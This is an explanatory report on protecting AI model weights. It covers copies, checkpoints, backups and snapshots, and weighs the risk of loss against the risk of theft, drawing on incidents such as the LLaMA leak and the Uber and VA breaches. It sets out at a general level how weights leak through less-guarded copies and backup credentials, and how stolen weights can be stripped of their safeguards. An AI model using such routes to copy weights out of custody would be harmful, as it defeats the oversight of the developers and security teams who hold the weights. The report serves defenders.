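# Custody of AI model weights: secrecy, availability and recovery

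## Model weights, copies and the goals of custody

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. After training, the weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who can read them and has suitable computers can run the model.

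Custody of the weights means responsibility for where every copy is, who can read it, and whether anyone can recover or destroy it. A custodian has to keep the files from thieves and restore them after a fire, a mistaken deletion or an attack. These duties conflict because the usual protection against loss is to make more copies, and a thief can steal any of them.

### Size and value

A model with a trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a portable drive. Storing each weight in one byte halves the size, usually with a small loss of quality, so a thief may settle for a smaller copy than the developer keeps. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect the weights of the most capable models, still considers size an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block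 than a transfer of a few pages.

The other parts of a model are harder to guard than the weights or less worth guarding. The architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit, is a small amount of information that many engineers need to know, and one of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere. Much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights combine the results of all the data, methods and computing power used in training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

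Running a model costs very little compared with making one. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, with a token being about three quarters of a word. At that rate, the $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Prices have changed since, but the difference in cost between making a model and using one explains why someone would steal the weights. A thief without the architecture might still infer it from the structure of the weights.

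### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card, because the file works without any contact with the developer. When a developer serves a model from its own machines, it can log requests, block accounts, filter answers, and install corrected weights if it finds a flaw. These controls run on the developer's machines, so they do not apply to a stolen copy running elsewhere.

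The closest public comparison to a stolen model is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights on purpose. Once the weights are released, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers can no longer observe or trace how people use the model. Malicious users can remove its safety features through further training and strip out the markings that identify its output as machine-made. A thief can do the same, and also has a reason to hide. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many safeguards are in the weights themselves. Those safeguards offer little protection once someone else holds the weights and can change them.

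The largest models need a great deal of computing power and skill to run or retrain, so the framework attributes the danger from open frontier models mainly to well-resourced groups. This offers little reassurance about theft, because those groups are also the most likely to succeed at it, and a thief who cannot run the model can sell it or post it online.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

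In computer security, protecting data has three goals. Confidentiality means only authorised people and systems can read the data. Integrity means nobody has altered the data without authorisation and no fault has corrupted it. Availability means authorised users can access the data when they need it.

Theft of weights is a failure of confidentiality. Integrity fails when an attacker changes some of the numbers to plant a hidden behaviour, or when a failing disk silently flips bits. A person looking at the file would not see either change, so custodians record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and check the file against it later. Availability fails when the file is deleted, or when it is intact but its decryption key is missing.

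Organisations usually express their availability goals as two lengths of time. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest acceptable time between a failure and restored service. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the longest period of recent work that the organisation accepts losing.

Suppose a training run saves its state every four hours, and the storage system fails at 15:00. The last save was at 12:00, and engineers restart the run at 21:00. The laboratory loses three hours of work, and the run is down for six hours. This would meet an RPO of four hours and an RTO of eight.

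Finished weights, by contrast, stay unchanged across millions of requests while a model is in service, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips. A year-old copy is therefore as good as one made this morning, provided it is intact and of the right version, so the RPO hardly matters. The RTO still matters a great deal, because customers notice an outage within minutes.

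### Kinds of copy

People often use "backup" for any second copy. The differences matter for custody, since each kind holds different things and fails in different ways.

| Copy | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Primary copy | The weights in normal use, under the main access controls | Serving users and doing research |
| Replica | A live copy that the system keeps in step with the primary | Continuing service if one machine or site fails |
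| Backup | A separate copy of chosen data as it stood at some earlier time | Restoring data after loss or damage |
| Snapshot | A whole disk or storage volume as it stood at one moment | Returning the volume to that moment, or supplying the material for a backup |
| Recovery image | A disk or machine with its data, software and settings | Rebuilding a working system |
| Checkpoint | The state of a training run: weights, the training algorithm's working values, and the position in the data | Resuming training after a failure |

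A replica does not protect against a mistaken deletion, because the system repeats the deletion on the replica. A backup does, because it stays unchanged. A snapshot also preserves the earlier state, but many storage systems keep snapshots on the same equipment as the volume, so a fire there destroys both.

Snapshots and recovery images can also contain model weights without the engineer knowing. An engineer who makes a backup normally chooses which files to copy, whereas a snapshot captures everything on the volume, including any weights someone left there for an experiment. A recovery image of a machine that serves a model may likewise include the model.

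A checkpoint saved during training holds the model's weights and other training data, such as the two running averages that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps for every weight. If a laboratory stores the weights and these averages at four bytes each, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 12 TB, six times the size of the file used to serve customers, which stores each weight in two bytes. Whoever takes the checkpoint gets the model and what they need to resume training from the same point. Checkpoints from late in a run may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Engineers also call any saved version of the weights a checkpoint, including the finished one, so an inventory that lists "checkpoints" needs to specify which kind they are.

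### The asymmetry between theft and loss

If a laboratory has five readable copies of a model, a thief needs to steal only one to have the whole model. The laboratory loses the model only if it loses all five. Each further copy therefore makes total loss less likely but gives thieves another target.

An encrypted copy is useless to anyone without the key, whether a thief or a custodian who has lost it. A copy with large parts missing will not run for either of them. The relevant count for theft is therefore the number of copies readable to an intruder, which may be far smaller than the number of files on disks and tapes, or larger than the custodian believes.

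Theft is also harder to undo than loss. A laboratory that has lost every copy of a model can train it again if the data, the code and the records of the training run survive. Retraining takes computing power and months of work, and the new model will be similar to the lost one but not identical, because small differences in hardware and in the order of calculations change the resulting weights. The laboratory would therefore have to repeat its safety tests as well. A leak cannot be reversed. A competitor with stolen weights can reuse them, adapt them or sell access to them at negligible marginal cost, as *CloakLM* describes, and *AI Security Priorities* adds that a rival state could erase what might be years of technological advantage.

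Whether secrecy should come first depends on the model. A leak is permanent, but its harm depends on what the model can do and on how soon better models are freely available. A company that loses its only commercial model may not survive the months that retraining takes. RAND notes that once a developer has made a model public, guarding particular copies has no further value. Custody of such a model can then protect only its integrity and availability. The case for favouring secrecy is strongest when a model could do serious public harm in the wrong hands and the laboratory could rebuild it, at a cost.

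### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades defences against theft into five security levels, based on the attackers each level should probably stop. Security level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, and SL2 covers opportunistic professionals. SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly state agencies, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable of them.

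RAND based its scale on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 specialists, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and reports that they sometimes disagreed significantly. The scale measures only resistance to theft, because the study did not cover integrity or availability. In principle, a laboratory could meet SL5 while keeping its only copy of a model in a building where a fire could destroy it.

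### The public record

RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023, Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days somebody put them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leaks began with a copy that the developer had given to someone else, so neither required a break-in at Meta or Mistral.

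Perhaps for that reason, the second *International AI Safety Report* appears not to count either case as theft. The report, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

That finding now needs a qualification. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for other businesses, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Later that month it suffered a second intrusion. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attackers hit an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and a day later used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines and more customer data. In its first notice, Fireworks had reported no sign of intrusion into customers'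 models. By November it had confirmed that the intruders gained access to incomplete model weights belonging to some customers, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026).

Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data" among the material compromised in the incident, while the Russian business outlet Инк also lists weights. Fireworks mainly offers open models, so much of what it holds for customers is probably their own adaptations of weights that anyone can download. Even so, the response shows how weights differ from other secrets. Fireworks revoked and replaced the exposed credentials, as 林 reports, but it had no equivalent step to take for the weights.

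Researchers had shown two years earlier that hosting companies were a weak point. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how a team from the security company Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. The team broke out of the software containers that separate customers from one another and reached other customers' private models and data. This was a test, and the platforms fixed the faults.

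By early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of an outsider stealing a complete set of weights from a frontier laboratory. These laboratories have lost other confidential material. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that in March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system made uploaded files public, exposing nearly 3,000 internal documents, some of them about an unreleased model. It does not mention weights.

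The absence of confirmed cases is fairly weak evidence of safety. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a state agency that succeeded would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

The public record on backups is even thinner. Laboratories publish little about how many copies of their weights exist, where those copies are, or who can restore them, and Bengio and colleagues note that some developers have made no public security commitments at all. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of backup sites would help a thief. But outsiders therefore have to learn how backups fail and leak mostly from cloud services and corporate networks, where failures are better documented but the data is different.

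## How extra copies lower the risk of loss and raise the risk of theft

Laboratories make most copies of their weights while training and serving models. Deliberate backups are probably a small share of the total, so a custodian who counts only backups will miss most of the files a thief could take.

### Where copies come from

A training run can write hundreds or thousands of checkpoints over several weeks, and engineers have reasons to keep old ones. Meta used them for debugging as well as recovery when it trained a model with 405 billion parameters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developers of Ling 2.0, a family of open models with up to a trillion parameters, made the final version by averaging the weights of 32 checkpoints from late in training, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). They picked the checkpoints that scored best, so they had to keep all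 the candidates until they had compared them.

Some training systems also keep several live copies in memory. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta built for runs of about that size. It divides the GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, into 10 to 20 groups called replicas, and places the replicas in different data centre buildings. Each replica holds the full weights and the training algorithm's working values. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops, then fetches the current state from a healthy replica and rejoins the run.

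Once a model is in service, every group of chips that answers requests must hold the weights in memory. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a training cluster by the South Korean company Lablup, describes servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips, each with 192 GB of memory, for a total of 1,536 GB. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight takes up 1,000 GB, so one such server can hold all of it. A company that served the model from 5,000 of these servers would have 5,000 complete copies in memory, perhaps spread across many data centres.

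These copies are hard to isolate because customers expect to reach the model online at any time, a constraint RAND also notes. The servers need a readable stored copy nearby, too, so that they can restart quickly after a failure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an engineering handbook, expects a failed text-generating server to reload the weights and restart in under a minute.

Memory can also hold data after a job ends. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that if an operator does not properly clear a chip's memory, the next customer on that chip may be able to read what remains. Lablup saw a harmless form of this when restarted training sessions read data that an earlier session had left in the servers' memory.

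Researchers make working copies to test a model, compress it or train it further. RAND argues that most uses do not require unrestricted access to the whole file, so a laboratory could give its staff an interface that resists copying. Without such an interface, the number of working copies depends on staff habits, and each compressed or retrained version is another file to protect. Guo and Tomlinson count employees, contractors and administrators among the people who might steal a model or expose it by mistake. They also include AI agents, since an agent working inside a data centre has an insider's access.

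Partners also hold copies, including cloud companies, customers who run a model on their own machines, and outside testers. The developer does not administer the machines that store these copies and may not learn of a problem until the partner reports it. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both began with such copies.

Most of these copies would make poor backups. A copy from an inference server could restore service, but it lacks the working values needed to resume training, and the company may have compressed it. A researcher's copy may be an old or altered version. A custodian therefore bears the theft risk of every copy but can rely on only a few for recovery after a disaster.

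### Why checkpoints multiply

Large training runs use thousands of chips in step with one another, and in most systems one failed chip stops the whole run. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to about 16,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Bigger clusters fail more often, and Salpekar and colleagues put the rate for 100,000 GPUs at one failure every 18 minutes.

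After a failure, engineers go back to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Frequent saves reduce the repeated work, but each save may delay training. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, traces the standard formula for balancing these two delays to Young (1974) and Daly (2006).

Let S be the time a save takes, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving takes up a fraction S/T of the run. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, so failures waste a fraction T/(2M). The total waste is

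S/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(2 × S × M)

For Llama 3, M is about 186 minutes. If each save paused training for one minute, the best interval would be √372, or about 19 minutes, and Meta would have written about 4,000 checkpoints in 54 days. The one-minute pause is an assumption and may be too long, because saving and repeated work alone would waste about 10% of the run, while Meta reported more than 90% effective training time even with restarts counted as lost time. A shorter pause would make the best interval shorter.

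The formula assumes that failures occur at random and that most of the lost time goes to repeating work. *SPARe* also gives a version for systems in which restarting takes longer than repeating work. With the same Llama 3 figures and a ten-minute restart, this version gives an interval of about 21 minutes, so the estimate barely changes.

Actual practice varies more than the theory does.

| Training run | Average time between failures | Time between saves | Saves per day |
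|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes, calculated with a one-minute save | 75 |
| Ling-1T (2025) | Not published | 48 minutes | 30 |
| Solar Open (2025), main phase | 56 hours | 134 minutes | 11 |
| Meta's 100,000-GPU system (2026) | 18 minutes | About 33 minutes | 43 |

The Ling developers chose an interval of 48 minutes using the same formula in different notation. The Solar Open figures come from Lablup, which analysed 55 days of training on 504 GPUs and detected 523 checkpoints. Each save delayed training by about 18 seconds, so the best interval was 45 minutes, a third of what the operators used. By the formula, the longer interval wasted 2.2% of the run, compared with 1.3% for the best one. Wasted time changes fairly little near the best interval, so a laboratory that wanted fewer checkpoints for security reasons could save less often without losing much more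 training time.

Meta's newer system can save checkpoints to permanent storage less often than it fails, because a failed replica recovers from a live one. The system needs the stored checkpoint only when everything has to restart. In effect, Meta has replaced some stored files with live copies in several buildings.

Most engineering effort is going into faster saves. The best interval between checkpoints grows with the square root of the time a save takes, so cutting that time to a quarter doubles the best number of checkpoints. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes engineers first shortening the pause for each save and then saving more often. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that with saves every 30 minutes, each Llama 3 failure would have wasted 4,096 GPU-hours on average, and all 419 together as much as $15 million at cloud prices. It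 proposes saving after every training step. *TierCheck* (2026) saved every five steps on models with 20 billion parameters and slowed training by no more than 3.5%.

### How many checkpoints remain, and how large they are

A training run can save often and still keep few files. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving a checkpoint every five to ten minutes, first to a fast local disk and then to shared storage, and automatically deleting all but the last three. Under that rule, a run keeps three checkpoints in each place however often it saves.

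The Solar Open cluster seems to have kept far more. Its storage use rose from about 450 TB to 963 TB over the 55 days, and Lablup names accumulated checkpoints as the main cause. Each save wrote 1,295 GB, so the increase equals about 400 checkpoints. Unless the operators deleted a lot of other data during that time, most of the 523 were probably still stored at the end.

Keeping only the last three checkpoints has a disadvantage, because some errors take a long time to find. On a run with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions to numerical faults, including chips that silently produced wrong results. Some investigations lasted several days. In one case, 32 adjacent parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Three checkpoints saved ten minutes apart reach back only about half an hour, so all three could contain an error like that by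 the time it is found. A sensible compromise is to keep a few recent checkpoints and a few much older ones, saved days apart.

A full training state takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 14 if it also includes the two-byte version of the weights that the company serves. The measured size for Solar Open, which has 102 billion parameters, works out to 12.7 bytes per parameter.

A 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 0.8 TB as served weights, at two bytes per parameter, and 5.7 TB as a full training state, at 14 bytes per parameter. Four thousand checkpoints of the full training state would fill about 23,000 TB. Meta's storage for the Llama 3 run could hold 240,000 TB, enough to keep them all. A checkpoint's larger size also gives little protection against theft, because a thief who only wants to run the model can take the weights, in two-byte form if available, and leave the optimizer's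 running averages behind.

Large systems write checkpoints in pieces, which offers some protection against theft. On the Solar Open cluster, 48 of the 60 machines each wrote about 26 GB per save and the other 12 each wrote about 2 GB. Someone who stole one machine's local disk would get at most 2% of a checkpoint, too little to run the model. However, pieces also spread to new machines when hardware fails. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), a replacement machine first loads hundreds of gigabytes of training data and checkpoints per GPU onto its local disk or memory. The shared storage system is a more serious target because it holds all the pieces.

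### The trade between loss and theft

Suppose a laboratory has n copies of a finished model. For each copy there is a chance p that something destroys it within a year, and a chance q that someone steals it. If these events are independent of one another, the laboratory loses every copy with probability

pⁿ

and at least one copy leaks with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

since (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that every copy stays secret. The table uses p = 2% and q = 1%. Both numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published real rates for model weights. The last column shows how costly a loss must be, relative to a theft, for the newest copy to be worth having.

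| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that at least one leaks | Cost of loss ÷ cost of theft must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.99% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 2.97% | 25 |
| 4 | 0.000016% | 3.94% | 1,240 |

The second copy lowers the chance of total loss by 1.96 percentage points and raises the chance of a leak by 0.99 points. It pays if losing the model would cost more than about half as much as having it stolen. The third copy has almost no loss left to prevent. It removes 0.039 points of loss risk and adds 0.98 points of leak risk, so it pays only if a loss would cost 25 times as much as a theft. In general, a laboratory that already has n copies gains from another when the cost ratio is above

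q(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [pⁿ(1 − p)]

and with these inputs the threshold rises about fiftyfold with each copy.

On these numbers, a laboratory that considers theft ten times worse than loss should keep a single copy and accept a 2% chance each year of losing the model. Few custodians would be comfortable with that risk, but they can reduce it by adding a second copy that is harder to steal than the first. If encryption or isolation cut the second copy's chance of leaking to 0.05%, the copy would be worth keeping even if theft were about 40 times as bad as loss. Each copy's chance of leaking affects the result more than whether there are two copies or three.

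The yearly figures also leave out repair. When one of two copies fails, the laboratory can make another from the survivor. If it does so within a week, the chance of losing both in a year falls from 0.04% to about 0.0015%. To catch failures in time, a custodian has to check the spare copies regularly. A leak cannot be undone, and the chance of at least one grows each year, reaching 14% over five years with three copies and the same q. Since the harm from a leak may shrink in that time, a laboratory should reconsider the number of copies as a model ages.

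### When one event reaches every copy

If each of 400 checkpoints has a 1% chance of being stolen within a year, the leak formula gives a 98% chance that at least one will be. That is plainly wrong for 400 files on one storage system, because an intruder who gets in can take any of them and one who fails gets none. The files are close to a single copy for estimating the risk of theft, and also the risk of loss, since a fire could destroy them all. The calculation's weakest assumption is that copies are stolen or lost independently, and it distorts the estimates of both risks.

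A common-cause failure is one event that destroys or exposes several copies at once. Let c be the yearly chance of an event that destroys all of them, and let p now cover only the events that destroy one copy at a time. The chance of total loss becomes

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

The chance of total loss never falls below c, however large n is. With p at 2% and c at 0.5%, that chance is 2.49% with one copy, 0.54% with two and 0.50% with three. The third copy removes only 7% of the remaining risk; if failures were independent, it would remove 98%. Keeping two copies and cutting c to 0.1% would lower the risk to 0.14%, a reduction about ten times as large as the one from adding a third copy.

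The correction for leaks has the same form. Let s be the chance that a thief obtains a credential, such as an administrator's password, that opens every copy, and let q cover only leaks particular to one copy. At least one copy leaks with probability

1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each copy still has a 1% chance of leaking, but 0.8 percentage points of that come through the shared credential. The chance that the model leaks is then 1.0% with one copy and 1.4% with three, compared with 2.97% for three independent copies. The extra copies add less risk because anyone with the credential can already take the model from the first copy. Copies that share a credential therefore add little risk of theft, but they may also protect very little against loss, since an administrator's account that can read every copy can often delete them all.

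People easily overlook causes of loss that can affect every copy at once, because they tend to think about distance. If two copies are in different cities, a fire at one site will leave the other copy intact. But if both are in one cloud account, closing that account by mistake can destroy both, and so can an attacker with the owner's password. If both sites run the same storage software, a fault in it can affect both copies. Any copy made from a damaged checkpoint will also be damaged.

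Meta's 10 to 20 training replicas show the limits of live copies. They are in different buildings, so a fire in one should leave most of them running. But they all belong to one training job on one network and exchange updates at every step. A faulty command to the whole job could stop or damage them all at once, so the system still writes a checkpoint to separate storage.

Removing a cause of loss that the copies share can give a thief a new way in. Guo and Tomlinson warn that connecting several data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic. A second administrator makes it less likely that one person's mistake destroys every copy, but also gives one more person access. Encryption reduces this conflict, because an administrator can keep a file safe without being able to read it. If the second administrator holds an encrypted copy without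 its key, the two copies share few causes of loss and no additional person can read the weights.

### The Daejeon fire

No AI laboratory is publicly known to have lost its only copy of a major model, but other organisations have lost data to a single event that hit many systems at once. In late September 2025, a battery fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that ran 647 systems for the South Korean government. It burnt 384 battery packs and took down 96 systems directly, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*.

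One of the 96 was G-Drive, a cloud drive where officials stored 858 TB of work files. *We Will Accelerate Recovery*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that the government judged the drive difficult to recover because nobody had made a backup. TechRadar says the data is permanently lost and that the other 95 systems did have backups.

Those 95 systems still went down. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) cites figures, obtained by the office of a member of parliament, showing that only 28 of the 647 systems (4.3%) had a standby server ready to take over and 19 had an equivalent arrangement for storage. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server. Backups elsewhere saved the data of the 95 systems but could not meet a short recovery time objective. The Asia Business Daily's *Redundancy Not Implemented in Cloud Environment* notes that a twin system in another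 region would have let services continue.

A single fire destroyed all 96 systems because they were in the same computer room. Assuming that their risks were independent would have badly misled a planner. If each system had had a separate 2% chance of destruction in a year, the government would have expected to lose about two of them, and a planner who multiplied those probabilities would have treated the loss of all 96 in one day as impossible.

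The comparison with model weights is limited because officials' files are mostly irreplaceable, whereas a laboratory may be able to retrain a lost model. But if the laboratory keeps the training data, code and records in the same building as the weights, one fire could destroy both the model and the means of rebuilding it.

Finished weights are small enough to copy to a distant site. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, less than a four-hundredth of what G-Drive held. A full history of checkpoints can be far larger. The Solar Open cluster had 963 TB in storage by the end of the period that Lablup studied, more than G-Drive held, and a second copy of all that would be expensive and attractive to a thief. A laboratory can send the finished weights and a few chosen checkpoints to a separate site and leave the other checkpoints where they are. If a fire then destroyed the old checkpoints,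 the laboratory would lose material for debugging and research but still have the model.

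## How a backup escapes the access controls on the original

A laboratory that copies its weights to a second site has to restrict access there separately, because the access controls at the first site do not apply to the copy.

An access rule is an instruction to the system that serves a file. When an engineer opens a weight file on shared storage, the storage system checks the engineer's name against a list of permitted users and returns either the data or an error. The list does not change the bytes in the file. If a permitted program copies the file to another disk, access to the copy depends on the system that runs that disk.

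Some copying tools copy a file's access list along with the file, but this gives limited protection. The machine holding the copy may not recognise the users on the list, and its administrator can usually override the list. The copied list also shows who had access on the day of the copy, so if a laboratory removes a researcher from the original's list in March, that researcher is still on the list in a February backup.

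Unlike access controls, encryption stays with the bytes wherever they are copied. A custodian who relies on it has to control the key as carefully as the file, and keys are sometimes easier to reach than the custodian expected.

### One weight file in four places

Suppose a laboratory keeps a finished 2 TB model in an access-controlled store. Only six people and the service that loads the model onto inference servers can read it. The store encrypts the file on disk but decrypts it for any authorized reader, as storage systems commonly do. The numbers are invented.

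Every night, the storage system takes a snapshot of the volume. Four storage administrators manage the snapshots. None of them is on the access list, but any of them can attach a snapshot to a machine they control and read the file there.

Backup software then copies the snapshot to a separate cloud account, so a fire or a rogue administrator at the first site cannot destroy every copy. Five backup administrators run that account. The software logs in with a credential stored on a backup server, so anyone who takes over the server can use it too.

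Once a quarter, the laboratory restores the backup to a test system to check that it works. Twenty-five engineers have administrator rights on the test system, because it normally holds nothing valuable. If nobody deletes the restored file after the test, all 25 engineers can read it.

| Place | Who can now read the file | What lets them read it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded store | 6 people | Their names are on the access list |
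| Snapshot | 4 more | They can attach snapshots to other machines |
| Backup account | 5 more | They administer the account and the backup server |
| Test restore | 25 more | They are administrators of the test system |

Forty people can now read the model, but an auditor who checks the original's access list will find only six. Each step had a good reason. For example, a laboratory that never tested a restore would not know whether its backup worked. But some copies are much more likely to leak than others, and the one on the test system is probably the easiest to steal.

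### RAND's category of additional copies

One of the 38 methods RAND lists for stealing model weights is to find an additional, less secure copy. RAND groups it with other ways of bypassing the main security system. Staff deliberately make some of these copies, such as backups and researchers' local copies, but the security team does not know about them or has not invested enough in protecting them. Others remain by accident, including training checkpoints and files that a researcher meant to keep only briefly.

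No publicly known theft of frontier weights has come through a backup. RAND's examples for this method, like the other cases in this section, involve data such as personal records, passwords and internal messages. They are good evidence of how a copy can become easier to reach than its original, because laboratories use the same kinds of storage and backup systems, but they can't be used to estimate how often weights leak this way.

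One of RAND's examples is the ride-hailing company Uber, which kept full and partial backups of its databases in Amazon's S3 cloud storage. *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, a 2018 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, describes two breaches. Until about September 2014, Uber let all its engineers and programs use a single access key with full control over everything in its S3 storage. An engineer posted that key publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and in May 2014 an intruder used it to open a file containing the names and licence numbers of more than 100,000 drivers.

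The second breach came in late 2016, two years after Uber stopped relying on the shared key. Intruders got into Uber's private code on GitHub and found another working key there. They said they got in with passwords exposed in breaches of other companies. The 16 files they downloaded included about 25.6 million names and email addresses. Uber had collected nearly all the personal data before July 2015 and stored it in unencrypted database backups.

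The stolen data was therefore at least 15 months old. A backup that old would have been little use for restoring a busy ride-hailing service, but the names and phone numbers in it were still valuable to a thief. Old copies of finished weights also stay valuable to a thief as long as the model is competitive.

In a post about its settlement with Uber, the FTC traced the problem to the company's software development environment, where engineers tested programs that could connect to the stored data. Developers often work with loose internal restrictions because strict ones would slow them down, so security depends on keeping outsiders out of the environment. AI research clusters probably face the same pressure to keep internal restrictions loose.

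RAND's other main example is the theft of personal data from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Issues Related to the Loss of VA Information* (2006), burglars took a laptop and an external hard drive from the employee's home in May 2006. The data was on the drive, which probably held records of about 26 million people. RAND instead describes the theft of a laptop with data on 17.5 million people.

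The employee was entitled to use the databases at work. He had taken extracts home for a project of his own, which he began in 2003 and could not recall working on in 2006. His managers did not know about it, and he had not encrypted the files or protected them with a password. Investigators recovered the drive in June and were highly confident that nobody had opened the files after the burglary.

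The employee was an authorised user, so the controls on the databases did not fail. The VA Office of Inspector General found that the department's security policies protected its computer systems from intruders and viruses, but that the department had no policy to protect data stored anywhere else. No one had a record of the copy, so the Inspector General's staff established how much was missing by interviewing the employee 12 days after the burglary.

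Before that interview, an official had added a statement to the incident report that most of the critical data was hard to read because it was in a statistical program's file format. The investigators displayed and printed some of it without the program. An unusual checkpoint format would probably not protect weights any better.

### Backup software that has to read everything

Backup software has to read a file to copy it. If a user locked everyone else out of a folder and the lock also applied to the backup software, the folder could not be restored after a disaster. Operating systems therefore let backup software bypass the usual access check. Windows has a backup right that lets a program read any file, regardless of the file's access list. On Linux, backup programs often run with full administrator rights, which have the same effect.

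Companies usually run one backup system for many servers. The central backup server holds credentials that can read data across the whole network and often overwrite it, because restoring a backup requires writing data. An intruder who controls that server can bypass the defences around the weight store. If a laboratory restricts its weights to six people but lets the company-wide system back up the store, it has also given access to everyone who runs the backup system.

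The most direct fix is to encrypt the weights before the backup software reads them, and to keep the key somewhere that would survive a disaster that destroys the original weights. A laboratory can also exclude the weight store from the company-wide backup system and back it up separately, with fewer administrators.

A central backup service also collects many owners' secrets in one place. SonicWall, a US firewall maker, ran a cloud service that backed up its customers' firewall settings. In September 2025 it announced that intruders had accessed the backup files for fewer than 5% of its firewalls. After an investigation with the security company Mandiant, it said in October that the intruders had in fact accessed the files of every customer that had used the service. It later attributed the intrusion to a state-sponsored group.

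SonicWall had encrypted the passwords in the files, but it warned that the files could still help someone plan an attack on a customer. It told customers to change their credentials. A customer's login to its own firewall did not protect the file on SonicWall's servers, however carefully the customer guarded that login. An AI laboratory's backups of its firewalls and login systems deserve nearly as much protection as its backups of the weights, because they can show an intruder how to reach the weights.

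### Snapshots and the permissions inside them

Another machine can attach a snapshot and use it like one of its own disks. Engineers depend on this for recovery, since the original machine may be broken. Whoever administers the second machine then controls access to the files in the snapshot.

In cloud services, the right to create, copy or share a snapshot of a server's disk is usually separate from the right to log in to the server. A person who cannot log in to the server that holds the weights may still be able to take a snapshot of its disk. Customers can also share snapshots with other accounts, and sometimes with the public, so one wrong setting can expose a whole disk.

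A laboratory can limit who creates and shares snapshots, and block public sharing for the whole account. Encryption adds protection if the key stays under separate control. On Amazon's service, for example, an owner cannot make an encrypted snapshot public, and an account that receives one also needs permission to use its key.

A snapshot can also expose data on the machine that made it. In July 2021 Microsoft acknowledged a Windows flaw, catalogued publicly as CVE-2021-36934. Windows stores users' passwords in scrambled form in a system file, and recent releases had mistakenly given ordinary users permission to read it. Windows locks the live file while the computer is running, so users still could not open it. But the lock did not cover copies of the file in Windows snapshots, called shadow copies, so users could read it there.

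The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, reported that researchers had shown the flaw was easy to exploit through the shadow copies. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, anyone with an ordinary account on the computer could use it to impersonate other users or gain higher privileges.

Administrators had to delete the existing shadow copies as well as correct the permissions on the live file, because the copies still contained the file with its old permissions. Microsoft released an update in August 2021 but warned in its advisory, reproduced in Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2021-36934*, that installing the update alone would not fully fix the flaw. The security company Rapid7 (2021) passed on Microsoft's warning that deleting shadow copies could interfere with restores, including those made with other companies' backup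 software.

Administrators could take a new snapshot once the permissions were right, but they could no longer return to earlier states. A laboratory that tightens access to its weight store faces the same choice. It can delete the snapshots taken before the change and lose those recovery points, or keep them and guard them as a separate copy. If it keeps them, restoring one later may also restore the old permissions.

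### Keys stored with the data

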